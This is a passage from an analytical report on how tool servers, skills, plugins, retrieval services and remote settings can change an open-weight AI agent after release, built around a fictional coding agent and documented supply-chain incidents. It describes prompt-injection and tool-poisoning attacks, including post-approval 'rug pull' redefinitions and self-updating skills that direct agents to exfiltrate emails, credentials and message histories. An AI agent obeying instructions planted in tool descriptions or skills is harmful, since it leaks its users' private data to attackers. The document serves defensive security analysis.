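# How tools, retrieval services and remote settings can change an open-weight agent after release

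## What is fixed and what can change in an agent run on local weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model without the developer's involvement. Often only the weights are open. Gillin (2026) points out in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that developers may keep the training data, source code and training methods private. Some licences also limit commercial use. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reserves the term "fully open-source" for models whose code and training data are also released.

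Open-weight models range from under a billion weights to nearly three trillion. Some need specialised hardware, while others are small enough for a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The company Vercel runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to many different models. Gillin cites Vercel figures showing that open-weight models' share of this traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Gateway requests generally go to copies on somebody else's servers, so the figures show how popular the models have become but are weak evidence of how many people run them locally.

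Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. The copy on a user's disk stays the same until someone with access to that disk replaces it. The weights θ define a probability p_θ(y | x) for every possible output y, given an input x. The agent's behaviour can still change while θ stays fixed, because x can change, and so can the program that picks an output and acts on it.

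### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it call tools and act over several steps. The program first combines standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into one text. The model reads this and produces more text. If the new text contains a tool request in the expected format, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end and passes the longer text back to the model. An agent fixing a failing software test might repeat this loop thirty times, opening files, running the test, looking up a function and editing a line, before it produces a final answer.

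Everything the model reads passes through the context window, the text it can take in at once. A chat template, a small program that ships with the model, lays out the conversation as that text and adds markers to show which parts came from the user, the standing instructions or a tool. Developers train models to treat these parts differently, but nothing in the context window forces a model to do so. Sentences from the agent's owner and from a stranger's web page both arrive as text, and either can be phrased as an order.

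Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. An analysis at Just Security describes the hostile form, where an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads.

### What an agent loads and queries

The program needs a way to find and call tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) explains that before MCP, each of M model providers needed a custom connector to each of N data sources, or M × N connectors in total. With a common standard, each provider and each source implements the protocol once, so the total falls to roughly M + N. For ten providers and twenty sources, that is 30 implementations instead of 200 connectors.

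In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, such as a code editor. A client inside the host keeps connections open to one or more servers, each of which may be a local process or a remote service. When they connect, client and server exchange lists of the features they support. The server then supplies the name, description and input format of each tool, and the host passes these to the model. When the model generates a tool call, the host checks it against a policy or asks the user, then forwards it to the server. Servers can also offer resources (data for the model to read, with live updates if the client subscribes) and prompts (instruction templates written by the server's author).

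Under MCP, the model decides which calls to make and when, based on whatever is in its context at the time, whereas with an older kind of web interface a programmer decides this in advance. Gaire and colleagues note that in many implementations context, metadata and executable instructions are not strongly isolated from one another, and that researchers currently treat the host's approval step as the main, and often the only, defence.

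The agent may also have other dependencies, meaning things outside the weights that it loads or queries in order to work. In retrieval, the agent sends a query to a search or documentation service, and the program adds the returned passages to the context. A plugin is an add-on to the agent's program that may include code, tool definitions or both. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches the agent a task such as preparing a software release. Remote settings are values that the program downloads from its maker's server, such as which tools may run without confirmation or what standing instructions go at the top of the context.

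An operator has good ways to notice a change in a dependency that is a file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The common SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a dependency, identified by its hash or by a commit ID, which refers to one saved state of a code repository. A signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. These checks can show that a file is unchanged and which key holder approved it, but a harmful file can pass all of them. They are also less useful for a live service, which generates a new answer to every query.

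### The test for a remote control channel

Some dependencies let outsiders change an agent and some don't. A dependency counts as a remote control channel when three things are true of it:

1. An outside party can change it after release.
2. The change reaches the model's input or the agent's actions.
3. The change takes effect without a new approval from the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it.

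The first condition excludes a weights file on the operator's own disk. It covers anyone who can make the same changes as the official supplier, including an intruder who steals the supplier's password. The second condition excludes a new logo on a vendor's website but covers settings that never pass through the model, such as a rule that lets the program delete files without asking.

The third condition causes most of the difficulty. An operator who turned on automatic updates agreed to stay up to date, but did not approve the particular update that arrives eight months later. Notifying the operator after a change doesn't count as approval either. A host that asks the user to confirm each tool call is harder to classify. The user can see and refuse the proposed action, but may never see the altered text that led the model to propose it. Confirmation limits the damage a change can do, but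 altered text can still reach the model through the same channel.

None of this is evidence of bad intent, because the same channels also carry bug fixes, security patches and corrected manuals. A documentation service that could never change its pages would soon be useless, and a vendor that couldn't push an urgent fix would leave its customers exposed. Most useful agents probably have several such channels. An operator who finds one learns who could change the agent, but not whether anyone ever will.

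### One agent, six dependencies

Heron is a fictional coding agent that a small firm installed on its own workstation in March. The firm downloaded an open-weight model and recorded the hash of the weights file. Each time Heron starts, it downloads a settings file from the maker of its program and the latest chat template from the model's public repository. It connects over MCP to a second company's tool server, which files bug reports and builds software. Its skill for database changes updates itself overnight from a volunteer's repository, and Heron looks up programming questions in a documentation service.

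| Dependency | Who can change it | When Heron fetches it | What the firm approved | Does the hash of the weights cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | The firm, by installing another file | Once, in March | This exact file | Yes |
| Chat template | Anyone with write access to the model's repository | At every start | The model, in March; nobody read the template | No, though it would if the template sat inside the weights file, as it does in some formats |
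| Tool server | The company that runs it | Definitions at each connection, results at each call | The tools on offer in March | No |
| Skill | The volunteer who maintains it | Overnight, if there is a new version | The March version | No |
| Documentation service | The company behind it and the authors of the pages it indexes | In the middle of a task, at each query | The service's address, but no particular page | No |
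| Settings file | The maker of Heron's program | At every start | Use of the program | No |

Suppose the firm checks the weights file again in November and the hash matches. That same week, the documentation service replaces a page about a payments library because the library's maintainers renamed a function. Heron now writes better code than it did in October. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the agent's behaviour has changed without anyone at the firm deciding that it should.

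In the firm's current setup, every row except the first meets all three conditions. Some rows are easy to fix. For example, the firm can close the chat template channel by keeping its own copy and stopping the download. The documentation service is harder to fix because a frozen copy goes out of date. The settings file probably has the widest reach of the six, because a single value in it could switch off the confirmation step that protects against the others.

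### Local control and the House report

The political argument over open weights is mostly about the first row of that table. Supporters stress that the person who runs a local model controls it. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in using AI, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. Her queries may reach the authorities if she uses a company's hosted model, but they stay on her laptop if she downloads one. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection, makes an economic case in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' production use of AI through programming interfaces, and open weights offer an alternative to renting from them.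 A downloaded model also remains usable if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions, according to the news agency IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

All this holds for the model, but only in part for an agent. When the dissident asks a local model to draft a plan, she sends nothing off her device. If her local agent searches the web for road closures, the search service receives her queries, and text from the pages it returns enters the agent's context window. Gladstein says local AI is still at an early stage because models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need.

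The fullest recent security case against relying on Chinese open-weight models is a report released on 20 November 2026 by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). In it, they compare the spread of these models with that of Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The report's 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive infrastructure functions, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* for the news site The Record.

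The chairs examined three companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take up to six months, though it could drop most of the others almost at once. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor coding product, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer worked it out. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairs acknowledged lower costs, greater customisation and less reliance on a few proprietary providers as reasons for such choices.

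Several of the House report's main security concerns are about the weights. The report warns that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), it cites researchers who got less secure code from some of these models when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Just Security describes a finding of this kind by the security firm CrowdStrike, that DeepSeek-R1 is up to 50% more likely to write severely vulnerable code when prompts mention such topics. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-Coder. A flaw like this is already in the file when it is downloaded, so a matching hash, which confirms only that the file is unchanged, does not rule it out.

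Safeguards are also easy to remove by altering the weights. Bot Mutiny gives the report's figures for the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu: its refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. That matters a great deal for misuse, but less for an operator who wants an unchanged model, because a tampered copy has a different hash from the original. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) sets out at length the complaint that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. That complaint is about how the weights were made and has no bearing on what can change afterwards.

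Other concerns, such as where user data goes and commercial lock-in, are about the software and services around the model. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company hosts the models on American servers. On lock-in, the chairs quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe China's approach as a mix of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sums up the strategy as giving the weights away and selling the stack around them. An operator who adopts that stack along with the model may end up with several remote control channels from one supplier. The Huawei comparison fits this situation better than it fits the weights alone, because a maker of network equipment keeps supplying software updates to machines it has already sold.

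The model developer's nationality matters less here than the political debate suggests. If the firm swapped Heron's model for an American one, the weights and the chat template would come from a different developer, but the other four rows of the table would not change. An analysis at War on the Rocks lists supply chain poisoning among the threats from Chinese AI, but treats the difficulty of auditing AI software as a problem with the technology, not with China. The reverse case, Chinese models cut off from outside services, appears in Chinese military procurement records that the House committees examined. According to IANS, one project required models from four Chinese developers on an isolated network with no internet connection, where outside tool servers and settings files cannot reach them unless somebody carries the change in.

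The two kinds of concern overlap in prompt injection. Just Security reports that Chinese models are more susceptible to it. Susceptibility is a property of the weights, but it determines how much the surrounding text can influence the agent, so a more susceptible model makes every channel in the table more dangerous.

The chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", which IANS describes as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list. Heron's list would include the weights, but the firm would still need separate entries for the tool server, the skill, the documentation service and the settings file.

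## Tool definitions that a server can change after approval

When the firm that runs Heron connected it to a tool server in March, somebody looked over the server's tool definitions (each tool's name, description and input format) and approved them. The definitions are stored on another company's computer. The model relies on them when it calls a tool, so anyone who can edit them can change what the agent does.

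### How the tool list reaches the model

Until July 2026, a client began with a handshake in which both sides exchanged protocol versions and supported features. A remote server could then issue a session number, which the client attached to every later request. The protocol version of 28 July 2026 drops both. As Model Context Protocol's release candidate post explains, each request now carries the client's details itself, so any copy of the server can answer it. For approval, the steps that matter are much the same in both versions:

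1. The client asks for the tool list, and the server returns its definitions.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context.
3. The user approves the server or its tools, often once, at installation.
4. The model requests a tool, and the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments.
5. Later the client fetches the list again, and the new definitions replace the old ones in the context.

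A server can return a changed tool definition when the host fetches the tool list a second time. Each tool is identified within a server by its name, so if the name stays the same, a host that remembers approvals by name will treat the changed tool as already approved. The call doesn't reveal the change either, because it contains the tool's name and arguments but no reference to the definition that the user saw.

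Suppose that in March the definition of Heron's bug-report tool listed a title and a summary as inputs. By November it also lists the last hundred lines of the build log. The server's owner may have added this because reports without logs were useless. But build logs can contain passwords, and nobody at the firm has decided whether to send the logs.

### The demonstrations of April 2025

The security company Invariant Labs published the first public account, *MCP Security Notification*, on 1 April 2025. It focused mainly on what the company called tool poisoning, in which a tool description contains hostile instructions that the model reads but the user normally doesn't see. The company ran two experiments on the coding agent Cursor with a tool that supposedly added numbers. In the first, the agent read files containing credentials and passed them to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user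 to confirm the call, but its dialog left out part of what the agent was about to send. In the second, the malicious server's tool description changed how the agent used a separate, trusted email tool, so that the user's emails went to the attacker.

Both descriptions were hostile from the start. The same disclosure briefly described how a server could instead offer a harmless description, wait for approval and then replace it, which the researchers called a "rug pull". They compared this to known problems with software package indexes and recommended that clients pin tool descriptions by hash.

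Invariant Labs soon simulated a server changing a tool's definition after approval. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the simulation on 9 April in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. A user's agent has access to a WhatsApp server and to a second server, whose tool the user has approved to provide a fact of the day. The second server later changes that tool's definition, and the agent sends the user's message history to a stranger through the unchanged WhatsApp server.

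Willison also credited Elena Cross, who had written about silent redefinition a few days earlier. In his post, he considered prompt injection in general an unsolved problem and said he still did not know how to make tool use universally safe. But he thought this variant was preventable, and that clients should show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change. Two days later, Invariant Labs released a scanner that looks for such changes, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

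These attacks are demonstrations, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker changing an approved tool definition to take over somebody's agent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, September 2026) still described rug pulls as attacks that researchers had shown to be feasible in the lab. Real malicious servers do exist. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied all outgoing mail to attackers, which it could do without changing its tool definition. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, since few people could notice one. The official MCP registry, a public list of servers, keeps no record of tool definitions, so investigators could not look up an earlier version there.

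### What changed in July 2026

The Model Context Protocol was designed from the beginning to let tool lists change, and its November 2024 tools page already included a notification for when they do (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The July 2026 version keeps the notification and adds several rules about the list, some required ("must") and others only recommended ("should").

| Rule | How it helps an auditor | What it leaves open |
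|---|---|---|
| The list must not vary by connection or as a side effect of other requests | Two clients with the same access should get the same list at the same moment | The list may change over time and may differ between accounts |
| Servers should return tools in a stable order | A reshuffled list no longer sets off a false alarm when the auditor compares hashes | An auditor still needs an approved copy to compare against |
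| Each list must come with a freshness period | The operator can estimate when the client will fetch again | The period is a hint, and the server may change the list sooner |
| Each list must state whether shared caches may store it | The operator knows whether a gateway may serve one copy to many users | A changed definition can reach all those users through the gateway |
| Servers should notify clients that subscribe to changes | A host can compare the lists as soon as a notice arrives | A server may send no notice, and a notice does not trigger a new approval |

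The ban on variation by connection is probably the most useful of these. A server now breaks the protocol if it shows different lists to an inspector and a customer who have the same access. Lists can still vary by account, for example to hide tools that a user has no permission to use, so an inspector with a different account cannot be sure of seeing Heron's list. A dishonest server could also ignore the ban, and somebody would have to compare lists to find out.

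The maintainers introduced most of this to make servers easier to run at scale. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) presents the stable order and the cache fields as ways to avoid repeated fetching and to let models reuse work on text they have already processed. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind the freshness field, gives an example in which the client uses its stored list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. When it next needs the list after that, it fetches a new one. If a change notice arrives earlier, the client discards the stored list at once.

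McCaffrey discusses the security risk of a server setting too long a period, so that clients keep stale definitions, and rates it as minimal. An operator who approved the March list has the opposite worry, because the stale list is the one they approved and the new list still needs checking.

Clients also differ in how they handle a notice. Model Context Protocol's official Python toolkit deletes the stored tool list before notifying the program that watches for changes, so that program can compare the old and new lists only if it keeps its own copy. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the command-line version of Cursor ignores such notices and picks up new tools only after a restart. Ignoring notices delays harmful changes as well as useful ones, but only until the next restart.

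The current tools page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), does not require a tool definition to be hashed or signed, or to be approved again when it changes. Its main safeguards apply to tool calls. Hosts should let a person refuse a call, show the inputs before sending them, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and keep a log. They should also make clear which tools the model can use, although a plain list of names might satisfy that. The protocol also allows a host to refuse any definition that differs from an approved copy, but whoever builds or configures the host decides whether it does. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* similarly describes the July version as a whole as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

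### Annotations and the maintainers' plans

A definition can also include annotations, labels describing the tool's behaviour. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a hint is missing, the host is supposed to assume the riskier answer.

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (March 2026), from the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes how a host might use the annotations a server gives its tools. The host might skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool from a trusted server, warn the user before a tool deletes files, or block tools that reach outside systems once the agent has read private data. It also acknowledges that annotations don't make a model resist prompt injection, and that a server can label a tool read-only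 even if the tool deletes files. It recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. When the community first reviewed the idea of annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers.

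That rule doesn't help much if a server stops being trustworthy after approval. A tool's annotations arrive in the same definition as its description, so the same person can change both. If Heron's host skips confirmation for read-only tools, relabelling a tool as read-only removes the confirmation. The maintainers acknowledge that most clients treat every installed server as trusted. An official interest group is discussing whether to add annotations that change between calls, according to the Model Context Protocol's page on the group. These could describe a particular call more accurately, but hosts would have another changing field to evaluate.

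*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 22 August 2026) lists agent identity and enterprise security as a priority area. It explains that callers are increasingly agents acting for a user who isn't present, and that servers need a standard way to recognise them. Heron's operator instead needs assurance that the server still offers what the firm approved. The post also mentions a working group on "server cards", descriptions that people could read without connecting to the server. An auditor could save these cards and compare them over time, though the server's owner would control them too. The July version was still the latest on the Model Context Protocol's blog in late November.

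### Where the threat taxonomies put the problem

Errico and colleagues sort MCP threats by adversary: outsiders who plant instructions in data, supply-chain attackers who control servers, and agents that overstep their role without any attacker. Changes to a previously trusted server fall into the supply-chain category. The registry gives little protection against these attackers because it only requires publishers to prove that they own a code repository or a web domain. It does not review code or scan for malware.

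*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, March 2026) lists 38 threats and groups them by the kind of fix they need. Tool descriptions that contain hostile instructions fall under semantic manipulation, where the remedy is to inspect and clean the text. Rug pulls, in which a server changes a definition after approval, fall under identity, trust and supply chain, where the remedies include signed definitions. A separate entry covers clients having no way to verify that a definition is unchanged since approval, and the July specification did not add one. Shen and colleagues also found that the 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, spreads rug pulls across several categories, none of which matches them precisely.

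In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) examine who could stop each of 49 attacks. Their worked example is a rug pull. Reviewers at the registry and at approval can see only fixed information about the tool, and it looks fine. The tool misbehaves later, while running, when only the host can notice. The researchers also compared 13 existing defences and found that most concentrate on the tools, leaving gaps at the host, in the network connection and in the supply chain. They judged each defence by what its design could cover and did not test how well it works.

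The taxonomies tend to treat changes to a tool's definition and changes to its behaviour together, and it would help to separate them. The definition changed in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp simulation, whereas in the example from Rostamzadeh and colleagues, the tool's behaviour changes while its declared interface can stay the same. Comparing definitions would expose only the first kind of change.

### How often servers change

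Most measurements so far are of related changes, not of tool definitions changing after approval. Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, with their version histories. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, which is about 21% of the whole registry. Among the multi-version servers, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed but their identifiers did not. Under the same name, 370 servers had moved their network address to a different host. A company that switches hosting provider would look the same in these data, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

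Compared with other servers, those that silently changed their tool definitions had about three times the odds of a high-severity security finding. This suggests a link, but the findings came from an automated scanner, and only 56% of the sample Kraishan checked by hand were real.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and got much lower numbers: 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days, and 11.9% of records changed in any field. Part of the difference is that Bharti counted all servers over a short period, while Kraishan's percentages cover only servers with several versions, over their whole history. Bharti also shows how easily one can overestimate the rate. On a typical day, 1.465% of records changed. If each change hit a random server, the share changed after 30 days would be

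1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%,

which is three times the measured figure. The same servers change again and again. The busiest 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, and about three quarters never changed at all.

Neither study observed the definitions that models read. The registry description is at most 100 characters long, and a server can rewrite every tool without changing it. The closest measurement of changes to the definitions comes from *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with changing servers. Between the first and latest versions of the servers it covers, 32.5% of the original tools had changed and another 22.1% were deprecated. Edits to tool descriptions were among the most common changes. A user who approves a set of tools and comes back several releases later can therefore expect many of the definitions to be different, nearly always for ordinary reasons. No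 one has measured how often this happens in a given month on servers people have already approved.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its version stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to a set of tools over 77 days and counted seven whose behaviour drifted, though the version pin showed no change. One reported current conditions, so its answers were bound to vary. Another drifted gradually, from a score of 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55. In a separate test with simulated rug pulls, checking a tool's identity before use cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. Such checks also raise false alarms. On day 69, a file-listing tool reached the maximum drift score because of a change on the researchers' own machine, and they excluded it from the count.

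## Plugins, skills and tool servers that change when they update

The company behind Heron's tool server can change it at any time, because the server runs on the company's own machines. Other add-ons are files on the operator's disk, which change only when something fetches a new version. An operator who never updates them keeps what they installed, including any bugs and security holes. Most people therefore update, which lets whoever publishes the next version change what the agent does.

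### How add-ons arrive, and what they may do

Many tool servers run locally as software packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Anyone can upload a package to either. An agent's configuration often names the package but not the version, so the package manager may fetch the newest release the next time the agent starts. Editor extensions usually update in the background.

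Skills mostly come from marketplaces. ClawHub serves users of the personal agent OpenClaw, and Vercel runs another large one, skills.sh. *SkillSieve* (2026) counted 49,592 skills from roughly 16,800 publishers in a snapshot of ClawHub. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to software developers, reported that publishing there in February 2026 required one text file and an account at least a week old on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nobody had to review or sign the skill. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that marketplaces now scan skills automatically.

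A marketplace entry may be little more than a pointer to a GitHub repository, where the publisher can edit the skill without submitting it again. Users receive the edit when they next install or update. Some skills bypass the marketplace and update themselves. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It ran every few hours without supervision and had the agent replace the skill's instructions whenever the site offered a newer version. The researchers warned that the site's operator could use this to hijack all 1.5 million users.

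Add-ons generally run with the permissions of whoever runs the agent. *Plugin4Shell*, from AIR, which sells security products for agent add-ons, points out that a malicious plugin starts with the user's access to files and internal systems, so it doesn't need to gain more. Skills have similar reach because, according to The Hacker News (2026), an agent follows them with roughly the authority of a user's prompt. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also describes a lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority.

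The difference between code and instructions still matters to a defender. Code in a plugin or local tool server runs directly, possibly without a confirmation prompt from the host. Written instructions take effect only if the model follows them, so the model might refuse, or the user might decline when asked to confirm.

Harmful updates reach operators in three main ways. The publisher may turn malicious, someone else may take over the publisher's account or repository, or a lookalike tool may attract users before an update makes it harmful.

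### A publisher turns: postmark-mcp

Postmark maintains an official MCP server on GitHub for its email service. The unofficial server that copied users' outgoing mail began as a replica of it. A developer uploaded the replica to npm in September 2025 under the same name, postmark-mcp. The developer already had 31 other packages on npm.

The first public account came from Koi, a security company that sells monitoring of such packages. By its count, 15 earlier versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email passing through the server. Koi's monitoring product flagged the version because its behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then examined the code. The developer did not reply to their request for an explanation but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies of the harmful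 version that people had already installed went on forwarding mail. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry dated 26 September in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

The Hacker News reported that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September. The harmless versions therefore spanned about two days, which conflicts with Koi's account of trust built up over months. Hardly anyone can have come to rely on the package in that time. The harmful version was then available for perhaps nine days before the public advisory.

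There is no confirmed count of victims. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total. These figures could both be right if the package was on npm for little more than a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would make 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi presented this estimate as a guess, and it is shaky because a single company's automated builds can download the same package many times.

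Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had been impersonated, so postmark-mcp was also a lookalike from its first day. It is still the clearest example of the first route, because the same person published the harmless versions and the harmful one. An operator who had reviewed version 1.0.15 and pinned it would have kept a working email tool. If the operator had let it update, the tool would have kept sending the same emails, but with an extra recipient that didn't appear in the agent's conversation.

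### Somebody else takes control

An honest publisher can lose control of the source of its updates. In the campaign AIR named TrojanPony, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add malware to 20 repositories belonging to real developers, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). People who trusted those developers had no obvious reason to distrust the change.

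TrojanPony is the most recent disclosure here. AIR published its findings on 26 November 2026, although the campaign began in July. Most of the campaign consisted of lookalikes, supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills that installed a program that steals data from Windows computers. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that AIR found 487 affected public repositories, of which 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make of an existing repository. The attacker's original account was gone by then, but the forks remained. One malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh, where the page showed that it had passed three security audits.

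AIR has also published a much larger figure for repository takeovers. It describes 925 skills as "hijacked" through the repositories behind them and puts the number of affected agents at 134,000, or about 145 per skill. The 925 may be skills that AIR's researchers showed they could take over, rather than completed attacks. In the same passage, AIR says it "seized control" of over 26,000 agents with its own test skill, although that skill linked to a page AIR could change and by design only collected email addresses. AIR sells protection against this problem, and nobody else appears to have reproduced its figures.

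An independent estimate of the same weakness is lower. *Context Matters* examined 238,180 skills and found 121 that pointed to seven repositories open to takeover, according to the security feed CraftedSignal. The owners had renamed their GitHub accounts, so someone else could claim the old names, but the marketplaces kept sending users to the old addresses. The most popular of the 121 skills had more than 2,000 downloads. The study is from March and AIR's post is from September, so growth may explain part of the gap. AIR may also have counted more ways of losing a repository.

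Attackers can also take over a marketplace. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, the AI hosting company Fireworks. The attacker used the exposed key to copy stored records of coding sessions, found unredacted credentials in them, and accessed several of Cursor's internal tools. One stolen credential gave access to the marketplace's cache, which holds the copies served to users, and the attacker replaced the copies there.

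Anthropic had not published the altered extension, and the malware never reached Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions. An operator who had vetted the publisher and the original file could still have received the altered one. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions. The extension was designed to give the attacker remote access to their computers, but this failed on most machines, partly because of errors in the malicious code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension still sent the attacker details of the machine and left scripts that remained after it was uninstalled.

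### A lookalike gains users first

The clearest case of the third route is a campaign on skills.sh that ran through July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it from archived pages and repository histories. (Zenity sells security products for AI agents.) On 2 July, somebody created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills.

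| Date in 2026 | What users could see | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The skills appear on skills.sh, one with 2,264 installs | Nothing: they are faithful copies of the originals |
| 6 July | The same skills | Code elsewhere in the repository is now harmful, but the skills are still clean |
| 11 July | The leading skill is eighth on the site's trending list | The skills now direct agents to download and run a program that steals credentials |
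| 2 August | The listings and repositories disappear | Vercel and GitHub have removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

A reviewer who checked the skills on 5 July would have correctly found them harmless. Six days later they were dangerous, but the listing had the same name, and its growing install count made them look popular. The stolen material included passwords and keys for cloud services, code repositories and databases.

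By 2 August, the site's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills, but Zenity Labs notes that these are not unique users. Individual skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs, and many users probably installed several at once because the skills came from one repository and referred to one another. The number of people affected may be much closer to the count for one skill than to the total. It could be even lower, since publishers can inflate download counts, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn.

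The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful. The attacker used both the packages and the skills to steal credentials, so much of the difference probably comes from where they were published. PyPI has dealt with malicious uploads for years and has outside researchers watching for them, while skill marketplaces are only now gaining that experience and scrutiny. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens more malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of reserved names with nothing in them yet. Because those listings are empty, a scanner would find nothing harmful in them.

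### What changes if the model is local

With postmark-mcp, an agent running on local weights would have leaked the same emails as one on a hosted model. The server adds the extra recipient after the model asks the tool to send an email, and no model can see that step.

The Cursor case worked the same way once the extension was installed, because the malicious code ran in the editor and did not need a model. People who use only local models had less reason to install that extension, because Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's hosted models. TrojanPony also relied on an ordinary program that came with the skill. Some versions ran that program during installation.

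Zenity Labs found four ways the malware in the skills.sh campaign could start. Three were ordinary code that ran when somebody installed or used the attacker's software, and these would work the same way on any model. The fourth was a written instruction in the skill, which worked only if the model obeyed it. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which tests skill scanners, found that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub required the user or the agent to install something else first, so a cautious model would often have a chance to stop.

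Running locally doesn't make a model more cautious, though. It may even be a disadvantage, because a company that hosts a model can retrain it or filter its inputs once a campaign becomes known, while a local copy will react to the same skill next month as it does today. The firm that runs Heron would find that the hash of Heron's weights still matched after each of these attacks.

### How many skills are malicious

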